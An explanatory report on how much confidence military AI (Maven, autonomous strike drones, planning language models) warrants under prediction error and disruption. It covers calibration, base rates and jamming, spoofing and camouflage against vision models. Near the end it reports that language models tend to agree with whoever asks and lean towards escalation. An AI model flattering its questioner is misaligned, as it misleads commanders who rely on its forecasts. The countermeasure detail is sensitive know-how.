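# Justified confidence in mission-critical military AI under disruption and prediction error

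## What mission-critical military AI is and why reliance on it needs evidence

Mission-critical military AI is AI whose failure can by itself cause a military mission to fail. It may be a model that recognises vehicles in satellite images, a program that helps a headquarters choose targets, or the guidance software of an attack drone. Armed forces now use all of these in combat. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran with the help of one such program, Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that can complete an attack without a working link to a pilot.

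People have to decide whether to rely on such a system before they know how it will behave in the coming battle. An official decides whether to field it, a commander whether to allow it in a particular operation, and an operator whether to accept its output. They must all judge from evidence from laboratories, test ranges, exercises or earlier fighting. How much reliance that evidence supports depends first on what the system does.

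### Three kinds of system

Perception systems turn sensor data into claims about the world, for example that a shape in a photograph is a truck. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery. Its computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the analyst's screen. The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024. According to the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old for this technology, and nobody outside the programme can say how the two compare now.

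Decision-support systems combine such detections with other information and propose what to do. One example is Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, which uses Maven's recognition models as only one of its inputs. According to CSIS, the version that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, and the system shows on a single map what analysts once collected from separate terminals. A user picks a target that the AI has detected, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the same program, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result. Large language models (AI systems that work with text) answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help interpret an opponent's intentions. Palantir says that its software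 makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Maven has spread quickly. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that an October 2026 agreement opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has also described uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

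Autonomous platforms are vehicles that sense and act without human control for at least part of a mission. The simplest autonomous attack drones use what pilots call target lock. The pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after interference breaks the link. The Kyiv Independent describes this as fairly simple machine vision, similar to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. Ukraine's longer-range "middle strike" drones automate more of the mission. According to the defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer finds the drone's position by matching roads and rivers against stored satellite images, searches the video for military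 equipment, locks on to a target and steers the drone into a dive.

Sources disagree about how much human choice remains. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that every system now deployed keeps meaningful human involvement, above all in choosing the target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Kyiv tested a fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea in 2026.

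### Mission-critical and safety-critical

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill people, injure them or do serious damage. Civilian systems of this kind often have a safe state to fall back on. A train with a signalling fault brakes, and a driverless car with a blinded sensor pulls over, so passengers are delayed but unharmed.

An AI system on a military mission may have no harmless way to stop. A drone that abandons its mission when jamming cuts its link has failed, as it would have if it had crashed, and leaving an incoming missile unclassified may be the worst option for a ship's defensive software. Stopping is still sometimes right in war, since no strike is better than a strike on the wrong building. But the harm from stopping depends on the mission, so a designer cannot assume, as in much of civilian life, that a system is harmless once it shuts itself off.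 Many targeting systems are both safety-critical and mission-critical. Software that forecasts ammunition supplies may be mission-critical but not safety-critical, because a faulty forecast might injure nobody directly but still lead to defeat in a battle.

A tool can also become mission-critical without anyone deciding that it should. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Those 20 people could not do the same work by hand if the software failed. Stanley has said that the platform replaced "six, eight, ten" older IT systems, and retiring older systems leaves a force with fewer to fall back on.

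### Mis-prediction and disruption

Missions that depend on AI can fail because of the model's own errors or interference with the system around it. A mis-prediction is a wrong output from a model in use, such as a false identification, a missed object or an invented fact. Disruption is anything that degrades the system's inputs, links, hardware or model during operation. In war, most disruption is deliberate, but some has ordinary physical causes. For example, the Hornet, a strike drone in Ukrainian service that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose contact when a steep dive points its antenna the wrong way.

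In practice, disruption and prediction error are hard to separate. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts quoted by Euromaidan Press take to be an attempt to confuse models that have learned standard vehicle shapes and camouflage. This kind of disruption works by causing a prediction error. Jamming can make an error worse by cutting the link a pilot could have used to steer the drone away from a bad target, so the drone acts on the onboard model's output without correction.

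Video of a failure may not reveal its cause. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, includes the case among reported glitches in the drone's lock-on mode. Such footage alone cannot show whether a weak tracking algorithm, a confusing background or a countermeasure caused the error, and each would need a different fix.

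### Why accuracy is not mission success

Test accuracy is the share of examples in a prepared set that a model gets right. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the other vehicles. Its accuracy is 95 percent. It finds 95 launchers and misses five, but it also raises false alarms on 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16 percent, point to a launcher. If the mission is to stop every launcher from firing, those five misses are enough to make it fail. A model that labelled every vehicle "not a launcher" would be 99 percent accurate but find no launchers.

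The figure also covers only one component, whereas a mission depends on a chain of them. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Human operators had sent it towards the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that software able to recognise objects such as propane tanks then selected the exact aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. It may have recognised propane tanks faultlessly, but that ability would not have helped it clear the building, and since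 the aircraft in the group emitted no radio traffic, there was apparently no pilot able to correct it. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions a milder version of the same problem, in which Hornet drones reportedly missed because their automatic lock-on did not account for small obstacles.

Robotics competitions have taught a similar lesson with much less serious consequences. At a 2022 workshop for the US Army, Timothy Chung, who led programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA, described a competition in which teams of robots searched underground spaces. He said that nearly every team had good component technology, but the best teams integrated it better. Some robots could explore and draw maps but produced no information that a user needed. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises the workshop.

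### What war changes

Civilian AI also has to cope with rain, broken sensors and unfamiliar streets, but it seldom faces an opponent working full time to make it fail. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), a paper on British defence, puts opponents who try to deceive the AI near the top of its list of unsolved problems, and adds that they may use AI to do it. A test error rate is an average over cases that nobody selected for their difficulty, so it can understate how often a model will fail against an opponent who looks for the cases it gets wrong and supplies more of them. For example, Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition, and a test set collected before the sheeting went up cannot show how well the sheeting works.

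Data on war is scarce, and much of what exists is skewed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the skew partly to where sensors are located and partly to deception. Forces often fight in places new to them, where a model has had few examples to learn from. Heather Frase, then of CSET, told the Army workshop that radar has had 80 years of incremental changes, performance tests and operator experience. Test designers use that history to choose which conditions to test, and they have very little of it for AI.

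Even after the event, it may be unclear whether a model was right. Scoring a model requires "ground truth", the engineers' term for reliable knowledge of what was really there. After a strike behind enemy lines, the attacker may have only a blurred video and the opponent's denials, so an error can be mistaken for a success and even be labelled as one in the next set of training data. Predictions of intent are harder still. CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people, and holds that no system can entirely remove uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

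The most important decisions are rare, and commanders cannot reverse them. Pearson and colleagues describe combat decisions as "high regret" when they go wrong. An air-defence crew may face its decisive engagement only once, so it may not get to learn from repeated mistakes, as a shopping site can from many bad recommendations.

Finally, deployed forces work with small computers and a crowded radio spectrum that is under attack, whereas developers usually build and test models in data centres. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that many engineering methods have been proven in cars, factories and energy systems, and now only need validating under adversarial, contested and defence-certified conditions. They also point out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while developers can update the AI models inside them within hours. Evidence about last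 month's model may therefore have little bearing on the one now installed.

### What counts as justified confidence

Justified confidence is a degree of reliance that the available evidence supports. Jennie Hwang, who co-chaired the Army workshop's planning committee, distinguished it from an intangible feeling of confidence and argued that it must cover software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration together. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define it as evidence-based assurance that a system will perform its intended function reliably and within acceptable risk margins. They ask whether a 5 percent error rate in ideal conditions, perhaps higher in unusual ones, is tolerable. The answer depends on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only offers advice. Confidence therefore applies to a system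 in a particular use, and the same model can deserve it for a reconnaissance flight but not for a strike.

A successful demonstration of an AI system is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a nine-level readiness scale designed mainly for hardware. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical parts tend to fail in repeatable ways, so one good trial helps predict the next, but a target recogniser that excels in clear weather may do poorly in fog.

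### Who decides, and what they need to know

The programme manager, who runs development and purchase, needs to know whether the system does its job in the conditions it will meet, which of those conditions the tests left out, and how to renew the evidence each time the model changes. A senior reviewer outside the programme approves or blocks fielding. The reviewer must ask who produced the evidence and whether they had a stake in the result. This is a current concern because, according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. The reviewer must also determine what risk remains and which limits on use should go with the approval.

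A commander has to judge whether today's terrain, weather and enemy resemble the conditions in which the system was tested, and work out what the force will do if the system fails partway through an operation. CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context their units may use a decision-support system, and revise the system's settings as the risk changes.

The operator has the least time, and the system's average performance matters less to them than whether the current output is right and what signs would show that it is wrong. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the Army workshop that the usual arrangement, in which the AI suggests and a person approves or vetoes, is often difficult and sometimes impossible for that person, because people judge a decision poorly when they don't see the steps that led to it. Speed makes the role harder. US intelligence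 officials have stated a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds across the whole staff. CSIS concludes that Maven Smart System can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, because its interface lets people validate the AI's labels. This shows that people can check the labels, but not how many errors they catch at such a pace.

### The two costs of misplaced confidence

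Relying on a system that fails can waste a weapon, expose a unit or kill the wrong people. An expert quoted in the Ukrainian report *Without GPS and constant communication*, from UNN, warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians. The expert gave this as a reason to keep operators involved.

A force also loses capability when it refuses a system that would have worked. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot who hit a tank with a drone that can hold its target through jamming says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, was disillusioned by how easily jamming defeated ordinary drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that this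 judgement was right at the time but that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. A force that stopped reassessing drones in early 2025 would have missed the change. Even when nobody orders them to reject a system, operators tend to bypass it if nobody has explained to them how it can fail.

The two mistakes do not get equal attention. Investigators examine the wreckage when a drone hits an apartment building, but when a tank survives because a unit left its guidance software off, there is no record that anyone would think to examine. The pilot's account covers only one hit, so it does not show how useful the guidance is. To judge that, a commander would need the hit rate with and without the guidance, under the same jamming and against similar targets, and a count of how often it struck something else.

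## How prediction errors arise during operation

A model can give a wrong output even when nobody is interfering with it and every part works as its developers intended. Many such errors occur because the data that arrives during a mission differs from the data the developers used. Others come from outdated records, the rarity of the target, or the way language models compose text.

### From a scene to a wrong label

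Suppose a drone photographs a fuel truck standing under snow-covered trees. The camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, which depend on the haze, the low sun and the angle of view. Software then shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts, so a distant truck may end up only twenty or thirty pixels long. The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings the developers tuned on labelled photographs. Its early stages respond to edges and textures, and its later stages respond to larger patterns that went with a particular label in those photographs. In a common design, the last stage gives one score to each label on a fixed list, such as "truck", "tank" and "launcher". A formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the software reports the largest as the model's confidence. If that number passes a set threshold,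 a box appears on the analyst's screen.

A classifier can mistake a fuel truck for a launcher for several reasons. Snow may hide the gap between the cab and the fuel tank. If most of the long vehicles near trees in the training photographs were launchers, trees raise the score for "launcher". The classifier may also have no label for this type of truck. Because its softmax scores must add up to one whatever the picture shows, one of the existing labels still gets the highest score. Developers can add a label for "none of these", but they can train it only on examples they thought to collect.

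Video introduces further problems. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme. Manson said that the first algorithms the Maven team sent to Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately. They could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made their markings flicker on and off. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. In later work on small naval drones, sea spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

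### Distribution shift

Snow and spray are everyday causes of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A new season, terrain, sensor or vehicle type can also cause it. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory systematically swap targets and sensors to learn how an object's signature changes with its material, the weather and the type of sensor, according to Naval Aviation News (2026).

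Maven's input data shifted substantially in February 2022, when the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Manson recounts in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI at first "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining can evidently correct for a shift quickly when suitable images exist, but in this case they existed only because the tanks were already on the road.

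A change in sensor data can make a targeting model much less accurate while it reports high confidence. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Simpson put the accuracy on this second set at "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's stated confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data and not the algorithm.

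The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so its result does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also did not say how many images were used. Military Times has since described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's description. The shortage of varied training images is still hard to fix. A maker of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, but nobody can do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles, so developers have turned to artificially generated images.

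The 2024 figures for Maven show that it identified 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but its accuracy varied widely with conditions. It fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year and Military Times cites. Military Times gives no human figure for the same conditions. People also see poorly through fog, so some of the drop may come from the conditions rather than a weakness specific to the model.

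Some people who know the programme make stronger claims for it. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, lists models improved "to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking among Maven's successes, but gives no figures. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), the agency's former director for analysis, argues that computer vision is mature but held back by institutions. Pierson's case rests mainly on two tasks, spotting changes across wide areas and following objects over time. The paper sets a higher standard for targeting. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target may have to tell a T-72 from a newer T-90. Such specific labels go out of date as armies modify their equipment, and secrecy rules routinely keep developers from getting the images they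 need for retraining.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a less favorable estimate from the field in 2026. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's rough figure for different software, and it reflects deliberate concealment by an opponent rather than the effects of weather. Matviyuk expects better results in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

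### Records that have gone out of date

Software can also process its input correctly and still be wrong about the world. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Military Times reports that people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials blamed humans, not AI. When Military Times published its account, the Pentagon had given no official explanation, and members of Congress were still asking whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target.

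Software that ranks targets and matches them with weapons treats a ten-year-old entry for a headquarters the same as one from yesterday, unless the entry has a date and the software has a rule that uses it. Better image recognition would not fix this kind of error. Confidence scores are also unlikely to fall, because an old record of a military building looks normal, whereas a photograph taken in fog differs measurably from the training photographs.

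### What a confidence score means

If confidence scores fell whenever a model was likely to be wrong, they would make up for many of its errors. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80 percent confidence to a set of outputs, about 80 percent of them are correct.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator takes *n* outputs whose correct answers are known, sorts them into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right:

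ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of outputs in bin *m*, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles. It labels 600 with a confidence of 0.9, and 540 of those labels are correct, so the accuracy is 0.9 and the gap is 0. It labels the other 400 with a confidence of 0.7, but only 240 of those labels are correct, so the accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the labels gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

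ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If the Air Force program's average confidence was the 90 percent that Simpson mentioned, its ECE on the second sensor's data was at least about 0.65.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) is only limited evidence that a model's confidence scores are reliable. A model that gave every vehicle a confidence of 60 percent and was right 60 percent of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would be useless for telling good outputs from bad ones. Opposite errors can also cancel within a confidence bin, for example if the model is overconfident about tanks and underconfident about trucks. The measured ECE also holds only for data like the test data.

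Confidence scores fail under distribution shift because they only compare the listed labels with one another and do not measure how unfamiliar the input is. A picture from a new angle may lack most of the features that separate a launcher from a truck and still contain one that pushes the score for "launcher" far ahead. Training teaches the network to give high confidence to the right label in the training pictures, but does not penalize high confidence on pictures the developers never had. Developers often correct an overconfident model after training by rescaling its scores to match its accuracy on a held-back set of examples, but this correction works in the field only to the extent that the field resembles that set. The basic form of conformal prediction, which produces sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, depends on a similar assumption.

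### Rare targets and false alerts

Even if a detector's error rates hold steady, most of its alerts can be wrong when the target is rare. The detector described earlier, whose alarms were right only 16 percent of the time, was one instance. If it found 90 of the 100 launchers instead of 95, and still raised a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it would give 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15 percent, would then be right. In general, if *p* is the share of launchers among all the vehicles (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

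share of alerts that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

With targets this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of correct alerts far more than raising the detection rate does. Perfect detection would raise that share to only 17 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

The base rate can change from one district to the next even when every picture looks just like the training pictures. Near a missile brigade's depot, where perhaps one vehicle in ten is a launcher, two-thirds of the same detector's alerts would be right. A change in the base rate can also make the detector's confidence scores wrong. Suppose the developers use a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, because a realistic set would need far more pictures to include enough launchers. In that test, 95 percent of the alerts would be right.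 If the developers calibrate the scores on this set, the detector will give an average confidence of about 95 percent to alerts that are right 15 percent of the time in the field.

Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on how the alerts are used. The detector is very useful as a first filter for analysts, who check 585 pictures instead of 10,000 and miss only ten launchers. If each alert released a weapon, more than five in six weapons would go to the wrong vehicle.

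### Invented facts and dropped caveats

Language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Nothing in this process checks a sentence against a record unless developers connect the model to a database or search tool. When the answer is in neither the training data nor the documents the model is given, a fluent guess may still be the most likely continuation. Researchers call these invented facts hallucinations.

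According to War on the Rocks, models tested on a benchmark called HalluLens hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and invented answers up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that do not exist. These rates apply only to the models tested, and companies replace their leading models every few months. The width of the range is more informative than either end, because it shows that one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. Short factual questions also poorly represent the work of a headquarters, where a model would often summarise reports that people have given it.

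Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, tested that kind of task in disaster relief rather than war. Two DeepSeek models wrote situation reports from social media posts about five disasters, and Kumar compared 261 of them with 121 reports by aid organisations. AI judges scored each report on how well it covered 15 expected topics. For Cyclone Idai, one judge scored the best group of machine reports about the same as the human ones (0.827 against 0.821, a difference well within chance), while the other three scored the human reports higher. Across the three main disasters, however, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day.

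Between 85 and 90 percent of the figures in the machine reports matched a number somewhere in the posts, so most were not invented. However, most of the official figures never appeared in the posts. A report can therefore cover every expected topic, stay close to its sources and still lack most of the figures a planner needs. Military staffs who feed a model intercepts or front-line messages should expect the same limit, even if the percentages differ.

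The machine reports also stated their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the human ones, in every combination of disaster and judge that Kumar examined. Once someone files an undated summary, later readers may not be able to tell that it is out of date. Summaries can also drop caveats, as when "up to twelve vehicles, unconfirmed" becomes "twelve vehicles". None of Kumar's 15 topics covers hedging, so the study does not measure how often this happens.

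Other mistakes look like competent staff work. To train a language model for defence, Park, In and colleagues (2026, *SALUTE*) had another model write deliberately inferior answers to questions on doctrine and military news. They asked for fluent prose with realistic faults, including incompleteness, overgeneralisation, weak use of the source and subtle confusion between military concepts. A reader without the doctrine manual at hand could easily miss them.

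Planning tools can miss a constraint that a specialist would apply without thinking. In a US Air Force exercise near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, AI tools took about eight seconds to propose ten ways of attacking a target, while human crews took 16 minutes to propose three. Some of the AI-generated plans were not viable. Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the exercise, gave the example of pairing an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He did not say how many plans were unusable, and thought two weeks was too short to build in checks.

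*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors more systematically by giving nine language models 136 tactical scenarios adapted from wars since 1945 and scoring their decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. Three models small enough to run on a laptop stayed below 0.25 in all but the simplest settings. Compressing them further to save memory lowered their scores, in Phi-3 Mini's case from 0.22 to 0.12. A force that tests a large model in a data centre and then installs a small, compressed one in a vehicle would therefore be relying on the wrong scores. Most of the models' breaches of the laws of war came from failing to identify the relevant legal constraint at all.

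These scores call for some caution. Urban scenarios may be harder, so the drop in scores does not prove that the models lacked training data on cities. Three of the nine models also served as judges and graded their own answers as well as the others', although they used checklists that military lawyers had written. The tests ran in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

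None of this work measures how reading a model's output affects a person's decision. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 survey of research on AI-assisted intelligence work, found no paper that tested whether AI assistance makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

### Predicting objects and predicting intentions

Whether a vehicle is a launcher can in principle be checked by inspecting it, but an enemy commander's next move has not happened yet, and the commander may not have decided on it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) accepts predictions based on well-understood physics and directly relevant data, such as the impact point of a ballistic missile, and calls for extra scrutiny of all others. Even the weather, which follows physical laws and has been measured for generations,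 is reliably predictable only about a week ahead. More data would not remove the uncertainty about an enemy's choices, just as recording ten thousand tosses of a fair coin would not help predict the next one. The paper also cites a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational models not based on physics had been adequately validated.

Human behaviour has patterns that a force can use. In Afghanistan, the US system Raven Sentry used environmental factors, news reports, social media posts and imagery to estimate which areas were at risk of insurgent attack, so that analysts would look there first, according to *Raven Sentry*, an article published by the US Army War College. The system's developers trained it on three databases of past attacks. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30 percent bright and there was no rain, according to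 The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*. The system forecasts how often attacks happen in an area, not what one commander will choose, and its forecasts hold only while the insurgents keep their habits.

The war with Iran began after the training of current models had ended, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study how the models forecast individual political choices. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests several models on 42 checkable questions about 11 moments in the crisis, using only news published before each moment. Given the news up to 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models treated military action as imminent. On a separate question about whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave relatively high probabilities, citing reported progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet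 4.6 gave a much lower one. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors.

The wording of a question may also influence a model's answer. In the interview with Bateman and Manson, Manson notes that models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found that they lean towards escalation. Human analysts are not a reliable benchmark either. Manson told Hendrix that before withdrawing from Afghanistan, the United States badly misjudged the will to fight there.

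A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy. A strike, for example, does not refute a forecast that gave diplomacy a 60 percent chance. To check whether events that a model rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, within ten points, an evaluator would need roughly 80 independent forecasts with known outcomes. An evaluator can get that many from vehicle images in an afternoon, but the same enemy leadership might not make 80 comparable decisions in an entire war.

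## How opponents disrupt military AI

An opponent can disrupt a military AI system by interfering with the radio links and satellite signals it uses, the scene in front of its sensors, its training data, the text its language models read, or its hardware. An opponent can jam a radio link without knowing anything about AI, but designing a pattern to fool a particular model usually requires a copy of that model or a similar one.

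### Jamming and false signals

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands, the returning video or the faint signals from navigation satellites. The jammer's crew has to know roughly which frequencies to cover and have a powerful enough jammer within range. A cheap first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by its live video, usually crashes once it loses the link. More elaborate drones may head home or fly on until they pick up the satellites again, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. In Ukraine, jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*).

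An opponent can also use spoofing, which means transmitting false satellite signals that lead a receiver to calculate the wrong position. Spoofing takes more skill than jamming because the false signal has to pass for the real one, but it can do more harm. A drone that loses satellite signals can switch to another method of navigation, while one with a plausible false position may fly to the wrong place without any warning to its operator.

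Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted craters to track how well Russian guided bombs navigate under jamming. These bombs steer by satellite rather than by AI. In an image of an area near Selydove from June 2025, the journalists found 704 craters, 285 of them outside farm fields. That was 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected there if the bombs had fallen at random. On part of the Huliaipole front in May to July 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5. The journalists credit new antennas that resist jamming. Russia's Kometa antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence reports mass production of a version with sixteen.

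The ratio is a rough measure because the journalists do not know where the crews were aiming. It also depends on the land. Near Selydove, about 31 percent of the area lay outside fields, so the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if no bomb had hit a field. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where that share is under 29 percent, so the two areas differ, and some of the apparent improvement may come from that difference rather than from better accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were adapting. Measurements of jamming's effect can go out of date within months.

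### Why guidance moved on board

Russia and Ukraine have both worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that can recognise a target and stay locked on to it. ISW describes Ukraine's effort as an adaptation to Russian electronic warfare, which was keeping drones from reaching their targets. Zhluktenko, the drone regiment's analyst, says pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact, according to El HuffPost. Target lock allows the drone to keep heading for the target after the signal is lost.

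Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the maker's head of testing says AI drones are hard to jam. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade describe another, the Bumblebee, as able to work under jamming with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).

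CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the Lupynis, says that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent with his products in preliminary results. He attributes the increase partly to the software's ability to follow a target through shadows and tree lines.

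According to a Forbes report that Euromaidan Press summarised, the commander of Typhoon, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, called a couple of tests of this kind of guidance inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background. He also disputes the claim that an 80 percent hit rate is better than human pilots achieve. Kate Bondar of CSIS suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

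The figures may also count different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 30 before they are close enough to lock on, and 56 of the other 70 hit. The hit rate is then 80 percent for drones that get close enough to lock on, but 56 percent for all launches. Target lock over the last 500 metres does not help a drone that loses its link two kilometres out. The definition of a hit also varies. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

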